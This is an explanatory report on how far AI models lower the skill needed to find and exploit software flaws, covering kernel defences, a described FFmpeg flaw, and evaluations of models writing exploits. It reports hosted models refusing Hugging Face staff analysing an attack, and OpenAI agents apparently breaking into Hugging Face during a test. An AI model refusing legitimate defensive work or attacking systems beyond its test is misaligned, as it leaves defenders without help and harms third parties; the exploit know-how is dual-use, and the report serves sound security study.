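# How AI models could let non-experts find and use software exploits

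## Software flaws, exploits and the skill they used to demand

A software exploit is a program, or sometimes a specially made file or message, that uses a flaw in other software to make a computer do something its owner did not allow. Criminals use exploits to steal data and hold machines to ransom, intelligence services use them to spy, and security researchers write them to prove that a flaw is real. Until recently, only a small group of specialists with years of practice could find a new flaw in well-tested software and write a working exploit for it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now do much of that work. How much this helps untrained people break into computers depends on which parts of the work required an expert.

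### What the kernel guards

The kernel is the core of every operating system. It controls the hardware, allocates memory and enforces permissions. A text editor cannot read a disk directly, so it requests a file from the kernel, which checks whether the account running the editor is allowed to access it. The processor helps prevent programs from bypassing the kernel by running it in a privileged mode and everything else in a restricted one.

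The Linux kernel runs 96% of the top one million servers, according to a count cited in *SoK*, a survey of kernel attacks and defences (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026). *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's documentation, lists its default guarantees, which mostly keep users apart. An ordinary user is not allowed to read another user's private files or memory, change the kernel's settings, or bring the machine down. The administrator's account, called root, is allowed to do all of these.

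The US non-profit MITRE explains in *TID-219*, an entry in its catalogue of threats to devices, that kernels run at the highest level of permission, so a program that exploits one can raise its own permissions. The kernel also checks what other programs are allowed to do, so an attacker who controls it can read any file, act as any user and blind the security software, which relies on the kernel for information. A rented cloud server is usually a virtual machine, separated from other tenants' machines by a layer beneath the kernel, so an attacker who controls its kernel does not gain control of the other machines.

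### A flaw is not yet an exploit

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the system should forbid. An exploit uses the vulnerability to get a result the attacker wants. A vulnerability can be hard to turn into an exploit, and a flaw in FFmpeg, a free library that decodes video in most browsers, phones and streaming services, shows why. The AI developer Anthropic found the flaw with its model Claude Mythos Preview, and *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it.

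The H.264 video format divides each frame into slices, and each slice into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. When FFmpeg smooths the edge of a block, it sometimes reads the neighboring block, but only if both belong to the same slice. To check this, it keeps a table with the slice number of every block. Each entry has 16 bits, so it can hold numbers from 0 to 65,535. Before decoding starts, FFmpeg fills the table with 65,535 to mark every position as not yet assigned to a slice.

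The counter that numbers the slices has no such limit. Real video uses only a handful of slices per frame, so this did no harm for years. But a frame built with 65,536 slices contains one numbered 65,535. When a block in that slice sits at the edge of the picture and FFmpeg checks its neighbour, the numbers match, and FFmpeg treats a nonexistent block as real. It then writes data outside the memory set aside for the picture and crashes.

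The mistake dates from 2003, and a 2010 rewrite of the code turned it into a vulnerability. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the mistake, according to Anthropic figures reported by PiunikaWeb (2026), which also reported FFmpeg's thanks for the fixes. The security blogger tosanjay recounts that other teams soon found the same flaw with their own AI tools. However, Anthropic had already published its description by then, and a flaw is easier to find once one knows it is there.

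Yet Carlini and colleagues did not rate the flaw as critical. It lets an attacker write a few stray bytes, and they thought it would be hard to build a working exploit on that. Hu and colleagues divide an attack on the Linux kernel into three phases. First, an error corrupts memory. Next, the attacker turns the corruption into the power to read or write at a chosen place, or to decide what code runs next. Finally, the attacker uses that power to reach a goal. The same phases apply to FFmpeg, where the flaw gets an attacker through the first but gives little help with the other two.

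### Getting in, and getting to root

Local privilege escalation means going from an ordinary account on a machine to root. The exploit is a program that runs on the target and makes requests that the kernel handles wrongly. The attacker therefore needs a way to run programs on the target first, such as a stolen password, an attachment that an employee opened, or a website flaw that lets outsiders run commands under the web server's limited account. MITRE notes in *Exploitation for Privilege Escalation* that intruders often begin inside a program with few rights and need another flaw to get further.

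Remote code execution means running one's own code on a machine over the network, without an account on it. Carlini and colleagues describe a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that let anyone on the internet take over a server offering a particular file-sharing service. That service runs inside the kernel, so the attacker gained root without a separate escalation.

Neither type is rare among professional hackers. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon of RAND, a US research institute, studied 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 that came from one private group, which she treated as a stand-in for a state's own hackers. She counted 76 local exploits, 71 remote ones and 25 client-side ones, which typically work when a victim opens a file or web page.

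### Zero-days, N-days and the patch gap

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it. In Ablon's data, zero-days lasted 6.9 years on average before they became public. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and a quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws that the group held. Ablon warned that the results apply only to similar collections, and they also predate AI bug-hunting. Researchers may now be finding the same flaws sooner, but the evidence here is a single case. Lee Jia Jie of the security firm STAR Labs found a Linux kernel flaw with AI help, then learned that another researcher had reported it shortly before (The Hacker News, 2026).

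An N-day is a vulnerability that is already public, usually with a fix, but still open on machines that nobody has updated. The patch gap is the time between a fix's release and its installation on a given machine. Carlini and colleagues argue that N-days can be more dangerous than zero-days because the fix itself shows an attacker where the flaw was. Even diligent owners cannot always close the gap. Linux's developers fixed Lee's flaw on 1 June 2026, but on 28 July Ubuntu, one of the most popular versions of Linux, still listed several of its kernels as vulnerable.

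### Why one flaw is often not enough

Thirty years ago, a single memory error in a kernel could be enough for a skilled attacker to compromise a system. Developers have since come to expect such errors and added layers of defence meant to make them useless to attackers. Some defences enforce fixed rules, such as marking the memory that holds the kernel's code as read-only so that an attacker cannot simply overwrite it. Others depend on a secret. For example, the kernel can place a random value, called a canary, next to sensitive data and check it before relying on that data. If an attacker overwrites the area without knowing the value, the kernel can detect the change.

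The best-known defence that relies on secrecy is randomised memory layout (KASLR), which loads the kernel at a different place in memory each time the machine starts. An attacker who has found a flaw that lets them alter kernel memory therefore doesn't know where to make the change, and needs a second flaw that leaks an address and reveals the layout. *Kernel Self-Protection*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, notes that hiding locations makes any leak more valuable. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four Linux flaws into one working exploit.

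Under the Linux threat model, a leaked kernel address is not a vulnerability by itself. Developers want to hear about such leaks and will fix them, but as ordinary bugs. An attacker who already has the rest of an exploit may need only that address to make it work.

Sources disagree on how much protection the defences give. Hu and colleagues examined 51 of them and judged 31 to be obsolete or possible to bypass. Carlini and colleagues expect defences that merely make an attack tedious to weaken, because a model does not tire of tedious work. They count randomised layout among the hard barriers, which they expect to keep their value. The kernel's documentation classes it as a statistical defence, and *Linux Kernel Self-Protection* (*;login:*, 2017) rated that class as generally weaker because a leak can defeat it. The two positions are close, because randomisation is a hard barrier until an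 attacker finds a leak. Its value therefore depends on how scarce leaks are, and a tool that finds flaws easily makes leaks less scarce.

In the FreeBSD case, one flaw was enough to take control because these layers were missing. FreeBSD did not randomise the kernel's location, and its compiler settings left the flawed code without a canary.

### From a flaw to money

Profiting from a break-in takes more than a working exploit. The table lists the steps in a typical break-in for money and how an attacker could get through each one before capable AI models existed. Some attacks need fewer steps. For example, someone with a stolen administrator password can skip the exploit.

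| Link | Needed an expert? | Could be bought? | Could be copied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an unknown flaw | Yes, in well-tested software | Yes, at a price | No |
| Writing the exploit | Yes | Yes | For many public flaws |
| Fitting a published exploit to another system | Often | Sometimes | Only in part |
| Getting a foothold | Seldom | Yes, as stolen logins | Yes, with common tools |
| Going from an ordinary account to root | Only where no ready exploit fitted | Yes | Often, on machines without updates |
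| Spreading through a network unnoticed | Yes, against alert defenders | Partly, by hiring people | The tools, not the judgement |
| Stealing or locking the data | No | Yes, as rented ransomware | Yes |
| Collecting and laundering the money | No, but it took contacts | Yes | No |

Expert skill was needed mainly for the most advanced exploits, and even those usually took only weeks. The developers in Ablon's data finished over 70% of their exploits within a month. But they were professionals, and their group relied on its own staff for nearly all the software flaws it used, buying only 4% from outsiders.

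People without such staff could copy published exploits. Hu and colleagues collected 121 public exploits for 102 Linux kernel flaws, all released since 2015, from conference talks, contests and researchers' blogs. Many copyists got stuck on the next row of the table. STAR Labs published the full code of its exploit for Lee's flaw, which in Lee's own tests gained root ten times out of ten on one version of Linux. The code contains memory positions specific to that version, so anyone who wants to use it on another version has to rebuild it. A person who only knows how to run a downloaded program would see it fail without knowing why. AI could therefore help copyists a good deal by getting them past such failures, even if it discovered no new flaws.

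Less skilled attackers have long been able to buy the skill they lack. Criminal brokers trade in stolen access, and ransomware groups rent out their software for a share of the proceeds. Underground marketplaces now also sell packaged AI tools that reduce the skill an attack requires, according to a summary carried by AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

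### Who counts as a non-expert

In this report, a non-expert is anyone who could not find or exploit the flaw in question without AI, which includes people who have very little in common.

A complete beginner may not know what a kernel is. They can type a request but cannot tell a working exploit from one that looks plausible but fails, and they may not know what to ask for when something breaks.

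A programmer without security training is much better placed. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a remote code execution flaw one evening and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. These were professional engineers at the company that built the model, comfortable with running software and reading its errors, so the anecdote is little evidence of what beginners could do.

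Security researchers call petty criminals who run other people's tools "script kiddies". In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues define them as low-skill, opportunistic attackers and expect them to gain the most from AI-assisted coding. They may know less about the technology than the programmer does, but they already have a motive, some contacts and a tolerance for breaking the law. These are requirements in the lower rows of the table, and a model does not supply them.

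Researchers also draw the line between experts and non-experts in different places. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a trial with 157 participants for the UK's AI Security Institute, was about "lower-skilled threat actors", meaning people below the level of expert offensive researchers. That group covers a wide range of skill, so a result for one part of it may not hold for another.

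### Uplift and dual use

Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with AI and what similar people achieve without it. If 20 of 100 beginners complete a task with a search engine, and 35 of 100 similar beginners complete it when they also have a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Uplift depends on the baseline as well as the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of evidence on AI risks, describes uplift studies as comparisons against a baseline such as internet access alone. A very capable model can therefore give little uplift if its users could have copied the same result from a public website or cannot put its answers to use.

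In its chapter on biological and chemical weapons, the same review describes an open debate over whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or brings in newcomers. The question also applies to software, and it becomes harder to answer when an agent, a model that runs commands and reads the results on its own, does most of the work and the person contributes little beyond the request. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared agents with human participants.

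Dual use means that the same capability can serve harmless and harmful ends. In software security these uses overlap almost completely, because a defender has to find a flaw before fixing it. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for exploits, and that the same general gains in coding and reasoning made it better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them. Restrictions on harmful use can therefore slow defensive work too, a problem that the legal blog Inside Privacy highlights from the same international review.

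Letting models find flaws but not write exploits may not separate the two cleanly. In the FreeBSD case, Anthropic's researchers might have assumed from the source code alone that a canary made the flaw harmless. They learned that it did not because the model built a working exploit.

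## Four views on how far AI lowers the skill barrier

Hardly anyone disputes that AI models have become good at finding flaws. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on every smartphone. In his blog post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), he wrote that anyone with some time and a willingness to experiment can now find security problems with AI, though he dismissed the excitement over Anthropic's model as "primarily marketing".

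People disagree about what happens when someone without training uses an AI model to try to break into a computer. Four views recur, and they overlap. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic hold three of them. They think non-experts can now obtain serious exploits, developers should hold back the strongest models for a while, and defenders will eventually have the advantage.

### The barrier has largely fallen

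Sperisen and colleagues, the RAND researchers who compared agents with human participants, argue that people who cannot write exploits no longer depend on more skilled people for them. Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands on the user's computer, can write an exploit for a known flaw on request and then run it. In the researchers' view, publicly available models have made complex attacks "broadly accessible to anyone who can install Claude Code". Installing the tool still deters some people, but a chatbot can help them do it.

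The move from chatbots to agents explains much of the change. Someone using a chatbot to attack a practice system has to run what it suggests, notice what went wrong and describe the failure well enough to get a better answer. A beginner can get stuck at any of these steps. An agent does them itself, and the RAND team's agents solved its exercises from prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. The team thinks it is reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

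Carlini and colleagues give a reason to expect the same with harder targets. They regard exploit writing as mostly a mechanical process of combining well-understood techniques, and they point out that most human experts do not invent new techniques either. If they are right, an expert's advantage is largely knowing many techniques and having the patience to try them, and a model can also draw on many techniques and keep trying them. Their instructions to Mythos Preview amounted to asking it to find a flaw. Another copy of the model then checked the reports and filtered out the trivial ones, so the model also did some of the judging an expert would normally do.

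Governments have endorsed a more cautious version of this view. On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cyber security agencies issued a joint warning to business leaders. The agencies belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published, they wrote that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and shortens the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it. They expect the most capable models to transform attack and defence within months.

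The agencies did not say which actors they meant or how far the barriers had dropped, and they cited no cases. Their wording could describe a criminal gang that gets more done with the same staff as well as it could a beginner. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026), one of the six, was more specific in its own statement that month. It wrote that attackers already use AI to make sophisticated attacks easier for "less skilled actors".

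Fortune (2026) quoted the strongest version of the claim, that "anybody with a computer" can quickly develop powerful offensive capabilities without much security expertise. The RAND researchers are more cautious, noting that nobody was defending the practice systems in their exercises and that testing only attacks leaves out any help AI gives defenders.

### Expertise still decides the outcome

Others reply that a working exploit is only part of a break-in. Someone still has to choose a target, tell real results from false but plausible ones, and adapt the exploit to the target system. In an undated assessment, *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the testing firm Irregular found that models relied on people to set the overall objectives, coordinate the work and correct errors. Such findings can go out of date within months, so those who make this argument also need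 to explain why these tasks should stay difficult for models.

One reason is that models are often wrong in a convincing way. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) describes the experiences of companies with early access to the new models. Cisco, which makes network equipment, wrote that a model's claims about flaws are fluent and confident but wrong so often that unreviewed output is "worthless". The security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with the new models, compared with its usual five to ten a month. About 30% of the reports were false alarms, although that rate fell after the company taught the models about the software they were searching.

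Stenberg had a similar experience on a smaller scale when someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it on curl and sent him a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His security team spent some hours on them and accepted one, which was of low severity. A beginner with the same report would not have known which one to pursue. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on the blog Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie argued that Anthropic's success stories were hard to judge because the company had not said how many false alarms the model produced before anyone filtered its output. A model that produces thousands of false alarms still needs skilled people to filter them.

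How much this protects against beginners depends on the type of flaw, and expert judgement should matter most where no machine can check the answer. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically, and they had no false positives in FFmpeg. An exploit that is supposed to give its user root is also easy to check on a test machine. Other flaws are a matter of interpretation. Three of the five reports on curl described real behaviour that the project had already documented as a known shortcoming, and it took people who knew curl to recognise this.

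A second reason is that systems differ. In October 2026 the security firm Hacktron discussed php2shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 69% of websites whose server-side language can be identified. Attackers scanned the internet for vulnerable servers after the disclosure, but Hacktron saw no convincing public evidence of the large-scale exploitation many people had expected. An exploit that works on one server often fails on another, which may run a different version of PHP or sit behind different software. Hacktron concluded that attackers must adapt the exploit to each target, and that this takes "serious skill from either a human or an AI".

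The last four words leave open whether the expert has to be a person. In Hacktron's own test, two leading hosted models managed the adaptation and three open-weight ones did not. A few months earlier, Pedhapati's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*, published on the same firm's site, reported that an OpenAI model built a browser exploit from start to finish with "limited nudges". Hacktron therefore agrees that exploitation takes a lot of skill, but believes the best models increasingly have it.

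Lee Jia Jie sees human skill as more important. In STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026), he wrote that AI helped him discover his Linux kernel flaw, demonstrate it and make the exploit faster. But he found that it reasoned poorly in places and had clear blind spots, and he called his own judgement crucial, especially in the fine-tuning. He also wished he had spent more time studying how the kernel works, because a person with that knowledge can find ideas the AI overlooks.

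Someone who believes the barrier has fallen could also cite Lee, an intern who was looking into the Linux kernel for the first time. He was surprised by how well AI found flaws there, and before the internship ended he had turned a second new flaw into a reliable exploit. However, he was not a beginner when he started looking for new flaws, because he had already written an exploit for a known kernel flaw. As The Hacker News pointed out, STAR Labs did not disclose the model or the prompts, which makes it hard to separate the AI's contribution from Lee's.

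Schneier and Lie add that models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and are probably weaker on hospital devices, industrial controls and the systems of regional banks. Someone who already knows such a system could make up for this weakness and use the model to find flaws that Anthropic's engineers would miss. A commenter on the blog objected that software in these fields is often so insecure that finding its flaws would hardly require a model as strong as Mythos.

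If expertise multiplies what a model can do, AI could help both skilled and unskilled attackers and still widen the gap between them. Axios quoted Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security start-up XBOW, who called a model "a brain without a body" that works best with a human of matching skill. Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks replied that attackers will not face the same learning curve as companies, since understanding attacks is already their profession. Klarich's argument is a good reason to worry about professional criminals, but it does not apply to people who have never attacked anything.

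Some sceptics also doubt the models' own skill. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a flyingpenguin blog post about Anthropic's technical report on Mythos, noted that almost all of the model's successes in one exploit test depended on the same two flaws, which the software's developers had already fixed. Without those two flaws, its success rate fell below 5%.

### Access matters more than skill

If a model can supply the skill, what an attacker can do depends on which model they can use. Carlini and colleagues and the defenders of restricted releases argue from this idea. The most dangerous exploits require the strongest models, and the strongest models have so far run only on their developers' servers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that this has held consistently in its own cyber tests. Developers can therefore choose and monitor their users and refuse requests. Weaker or less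 restricted models will eventually catch up, but until then the owners of important software can fix the flaws that the strongest models find.

Anthropic made this choice with Mythos Preview, which it gave to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, in April 2026 under a programme called Project Glasswing. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name the model's skill at building exploits as one of the main reasons for the choice. They were most concerned that it could turn flaws into the components of an attack and join them into a complete one.

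Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that Anthropic wanted to offer models of this strength widely once it had safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous output. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with its riskiest functions blocked, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*.

OpenAI has also withheld a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, from the general public, and its Daybreak programme gives vetted researchers access to stronger cyber capabilities. The researcher who found the php2shell flaws used a model he had received through Daybreak, and he worked with PHP's developers on the fix. Hacktron suggests that this arrangement may limit crime, because providers check and monitor the users of the best models, so anyone who attacks with one risks leaving a trail. If php2shell requires such a model and most attackers have only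 open-weight ones, this could help explain why so few servers were compromised. Hacktron offers this as a hypothesis and doubts that it is the only cause.

The argument fails if the delay is too short to be useful. Health-ISAC, which health companies use to share threat information, warned that vetted defenders might have these capabilities to themselves for less time than Anthropic intended, Jill Hughes reported for TechTarget. It cited claims of unauthorised access and a Chinese competitor that might already have a comparable model. *Who Pays?*, from the US think tank CSIS, concluded that the spread of the capability may be inevitable.

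Cheaper models may also be good enough, even if they don't match the best. AISLE, a company that sells AI bug-hunting, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight other models it tested detected the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had exploited. One was a small model that cost 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure use. But AISLE had given the models the vulnerable code, which made the task far easier than searching a whole operating system, and recognising a flaw doesn't mean a model can exploit it. Ziegler argued more generally to CyberScoop that once a cheap model can make progress on a task, its users can afford to let it try many more times than an expensive one, which it sometimes overtakes.

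### What restriction costs smaller defenders

Critics object that a programme for 50 organisations leaves out nearly everyone who has software to protect. *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new*, from the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, argues that defenders outside the programme cannot use the best models to scan their own code now, while it matters. It adds that "the little guy tends to lose" when a company or a regulator decides who gets access. Schneier and Lie accept that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but they do not want a private company to decide alone which critical systems get protection first. They also doubt that 50 companies can replace the knowledge spread across the whole research community.

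Even defenders on the list can have trouble getting access. Anthropic offered access to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation, and Stenberg signed a contract for it. Weeks later he still had no access, and someone else offered to run the model for him. His project, curl, is one of the most widely used programs in the world, so smaller projects are unlikely to get better treatment.

The blocks on public models can also hinder defenders during an emergency. In July 2026 an attacker broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hosted models refused to help its staff analyse the attack because the logs were full of real attack commands, so the staff used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines instead. In an account quoted by Simon Willison, written before they knew who was responsible, they complained that usage policies had blocked their work while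 the attacker was bound by none. OpenAI later found that its own agents had likely carried out the attack during a test, so the case is not evidence about whether criminals can get past safeguards.

In *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Hugging Face argues that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders by giving defenders access to the same class of tools as attackers. The company has a commercial interest in open models, as Anthropic does in hosted ones.

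Supporters of restriction reply that defenders can do a lot with the models they already have. The security executive Phil Venables told Axios, in *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), that companies without Mythos could run an ordinary model on their code and would find plenty of flaws. Carlini and colleagues gave the same advice in April. Their previous model, Opus 4.6, found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked but almost never managed to write an exploit by itself. A model that finds flaws but rarely exploits them gives defenders most of what they need, while attackers must still write the exploit, so it is much safer to release than one that does both. This argument holds only while public models remain poor at writing exploits.

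### Defenders gain more in the end

The optimistic case rests largely on the history of fuzzers, programs that feed random inputs to other software and watch for crashes that may point to vulnerabilities. When people first ran fuzzers on a large scale, some worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic acknowledge that attackers did. But developers adopted fuzzers too, and projects such as OSS-Fuzz now use them to test important open-source software. The researchers expect language models to follow the same path and eventually help defenders more than attackers.

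They base this on timing as well as history. Developers can run a model on new code before anyone else sees it, so the flaws they remove then never reach an attacker. Stenberg's project, curl, offers some support for the idea that flaws become scarcer. Earlier AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, and he reports that new bugs are slowly becoming harder to find. However, many projects lack an experienced security team like curl's, which can check and repair what the tools report.

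The comparison with fuzzers is weaker for non-experts. Fuzzers produce crashes, but it still took an expert to turn a crash into an exploit, so attackers found more flaws while the number of people who could exploit them did not grow much. A model that also writes the exploit removes this limit. The history of fuzzers is good evidence that defenders can adopt a new tool on a large scale, but it is less useful for predicting what happens when the tool also replaces the attacker's skill.

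The patch gap is another difficulty, and it never closes on systems that no longer receive updates. The Five Eyes agencies call these systems "easy targets" and urge companies to address them. The agencies and Anthropic both expect AI to improve defence over time, but warn of danger before then. Carlini and colleagues write that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release models carelessly, and that the transition may be "tumultuous" even if developers are careful. They do not say how long the transition will last.

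### Which views fit together

Some of these disagreements arise because people have different targets in mind. The RAND team based its claim about novices partly on Opus 4.6, which Anthropic found nearly useless for writing exploits. These findings can both be right because the RAND exercises used practice systems with no one defending them, while Anthropic tested the model on the Firefox browser, where it produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. A beginner could therefore have become able to attack neglected machines in early 2026 while well-defended software stayed out of reach.

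This also limits what restricted access can achieve. If ordinary public models are enough to break into machines that haven't been updated, keeping Mythos from the public does little for their owners. Restriction mainly protects software that weaker models cannot exploit, so the case for it is strongest for new flaws in kernels, browsers and other well-tested programs.

The belief that exploitation takes expertise fits well with restricting access to models if a model can supply that expertise, as Hacktron thinks. If a person has to supply it, as Lee's experience suggests, then releasing a model widely is less dangerous where beginners are concerned, although skilled attackers would still benefit. People who hold any of these positions can also be optimistic about defenders. Anthropic and Hugging Face both think AI can strengthen defence, but they disagree about who should have the best tools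 in the meantime.

### The questions on which they part

Seven questions separate the views:

- Can models do the expert's work alone? If a person has to rescue the model at difficult moments, a non-expert will fail where Lee succeeded.
- Do novices benefit? An agent that performs well for its developers may do less for someone who cannot tell when it has gone wrong.
- What have low-skilled attackers done? If the barrier has largely fallen, people with little skill should be turning up in investigations of real break-ins, using methods they could not have managed before.
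- Does an exploit lead to harm? Hacktron believes that a determined attacker with today's tools could probably compromise most of the 500 largest US companies, yet sees nothing close to that happening. TrustedSec's *Mythos memory loss and the part infosec keeps missing*, from a security consultancy, argues that stolen passwords, phishing and known flaws remain the bigger problem for most organisations.
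- Do safeguards hold? Vetting and refusals buy time only if they stop people with bad intentions, and they cost defenders less if they can recognise legitimate work.
- How close are open-weight models? Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so the distance between these models and the best hosted ones limits how long restriction can work. AISI calls the size of this gap a live question.
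- Can fixes keep pace? When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Defenders will benefit from such discoveries only if they can repair flaws, and install the repairs, faster than attackers can exploit them.

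## Whether models can find and exploit kernel flaws without an expert

Breaking into a kernel used to require an expert to choose which code to read, recognise a mistake in it, build an exploit and check that it worked. Tests of AI models usually cover only some of these steps, and the people who run the tests are nearly always experts. Whether a non-expert could get the same result therefore depends partly on what the researchers did before the model started and after it finished.

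### Early results, 2024 and 2025

In 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign tested an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had the published description of each flaw, but only one (7%) without the descriptions. GPT-4 could turn a description into an attack, but a person first had to find the flaw and describe it.

A year later, a model found a new flaw in the Linux kernel, though an expert was involved. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, the security researcher Sean Heelan describes checking ksmbd, a part of the kernel that shares files over a network. He had already found flaws there and was curious whether OpenAI's new model o3 would find them too. He gave o3 no tools and built no agent around it, so it could only read the code he sent.

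In 8 of 100 runs, o3 found the known flaw that Heelan used as a test, according to Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*. He also gave it about 12,000 lines of code, covering all the commands that ksmbd handles, and it reported a flaw he had not known about.

A beginner would have struggled to repeat Heelan's work. If they had asked o3 once, they would probably have missed the test flaw. Asking a hundred times would have left them with many answers to judge, which Heelan could do because he knew the code. He had also chosen the component. His account covers finding the flaw, not exploiting it.

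### Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview

In tests published in April 2026, Carlini and colleagues left much more to the model. They put a program and its source code in a container, a sealed environment without an internet connection, and asked Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a mistake might be and ran the program to test the guess, repeating this as needed.

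The researchers also had the model rate every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. They then started separate copies of the model on different files, beginning with the top-rated ones, so that the copies did not all find the same flaw. The researchers only had to name the project because the model decided where to look, whereas Heelan had made that decision for o3.

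One test covered about a thousand open-source projects, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 points where data enters them. The researchers graded the worst crash the model could cause from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next. The highest level Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 reached was 3, and it did so once. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs. Ten successes in roughly 7,000 attempts is a low rate, but an attacker can try as often as the budget allows.

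The Firefox test asked models to write exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, compared with two for Opus 4.6, and gained partial control in 29 more cases.

The researchers drew up a list of 100 Linux kernel memory flaws disclosed in 2024 and 2025. Mythos Preview picked out 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write a local privilege escalation exploit for each, combining it with other flaws where one was not enough. More than half of the attempts succeeded. The model started with little more than a flaw's catalogue number and a pointer to its fix, and one of the more difficult exploits took it less than a day and cost under $2,000. Carlini and colleagues say such work has usually taken a skilled researcher days or weeks.

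The FreeBSD flaw that gives an attacker root over the network allows a more direct comparison of two models. An outside security company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaw, but people had to guide it. The newer model, Mythos Preview, exploited it without help after the initial request, so it did not need an expert for this one task.

The model was also good at rating the severity of its discoveries. Anthropic hired security professionals to review 198 of its reports, and they gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. The results at curl were much worse, with developers accepting one of the five "confirmed" flaws Mythos Preview reported. The difference may be partly because Anthropic sorted the findings first and sent reviewers only the most serious. The person who ran the model on curl may have filtered less, and curl's developers had already removed many of the easier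 bugs.

Mythos Preview failed at the most dangerous type of attack on Linux, the remote exploit. In several thousand scans of the kernel, it found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, but Linux's layered defences stopped it from producing a working remote exploit. Carlini, an experienced researcher, said in a conference talk quoted in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* that models had helped him find several "remotely exploitable" flaws in the Linux kernel, and added: "I have never found one of these in my life before." However, a flaw that looks remotely exploitable must still be turned into a working exploit, which Mythos Preview did not manage in the April tests.

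The researchers ran the model a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines over the network but not take them over. The run that found it cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure only makes sense in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed.

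### How well the April results hold up

The count of 181 Firefox exploits became one of the best-known figures about Mythos Preview, but Anthropic notes in a footnote that the target only imitated the part of Firefox that handles web pages, without its usual sandbox or the browser's other defences. An exploit that works there would not take over the computer of someone who visits a malicious page, because the attacker would still have to get out of the sandbox. Carlini and colleagues report that the model also built complete attacks on real browsers, in one case by combining four flaws. They gave no details because those flaws were still unpatched in April.

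The second qualification is that nearly all of the 181 successes depended on the two flaws that flyingpenguin pointed out. The number is therefore poor evidence that the model can exploit whatever flaw it is given. But an attacker needs only one way in, and a model that can pick the two most useful flaws out of a long list can do something a beginner could not.

The Linux test has a different weakness, because all 100 flaws were already public and the model might have remembered exploits from its training data. In a few cases it did refer to published explanations of how to exploit a flaw. Carlini and colleagues doubt that memory explains the results, because Mythos Preview wrote equally sophisticated exploits for previously unknown flaws. Outsiders could check very little of this at the time, because Anthropic would not describe a flaw until the software's developers had fixed it.

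Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of several withheld documents. When it releases one of them, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the document existed in April, which guards against Anthropic inventing its evidence afterwards. Until then, as the researchers admit, a fingerprint proves nothing about the document's content, and the file could even be empty.

In a later study of known flaws, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 fixes for the Windows kernel. Microsoft does not publish the Windows source code, so the model had less information than it did on Linux. It still produced eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user SYSTEM privileges, the Windows equivalent of root. Anthropic's public models, with their safeguards switched off, also built some exploits, but fewer. These results weaken the idea that the April results depended on source code, although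 Anthropic was still testing its own models.

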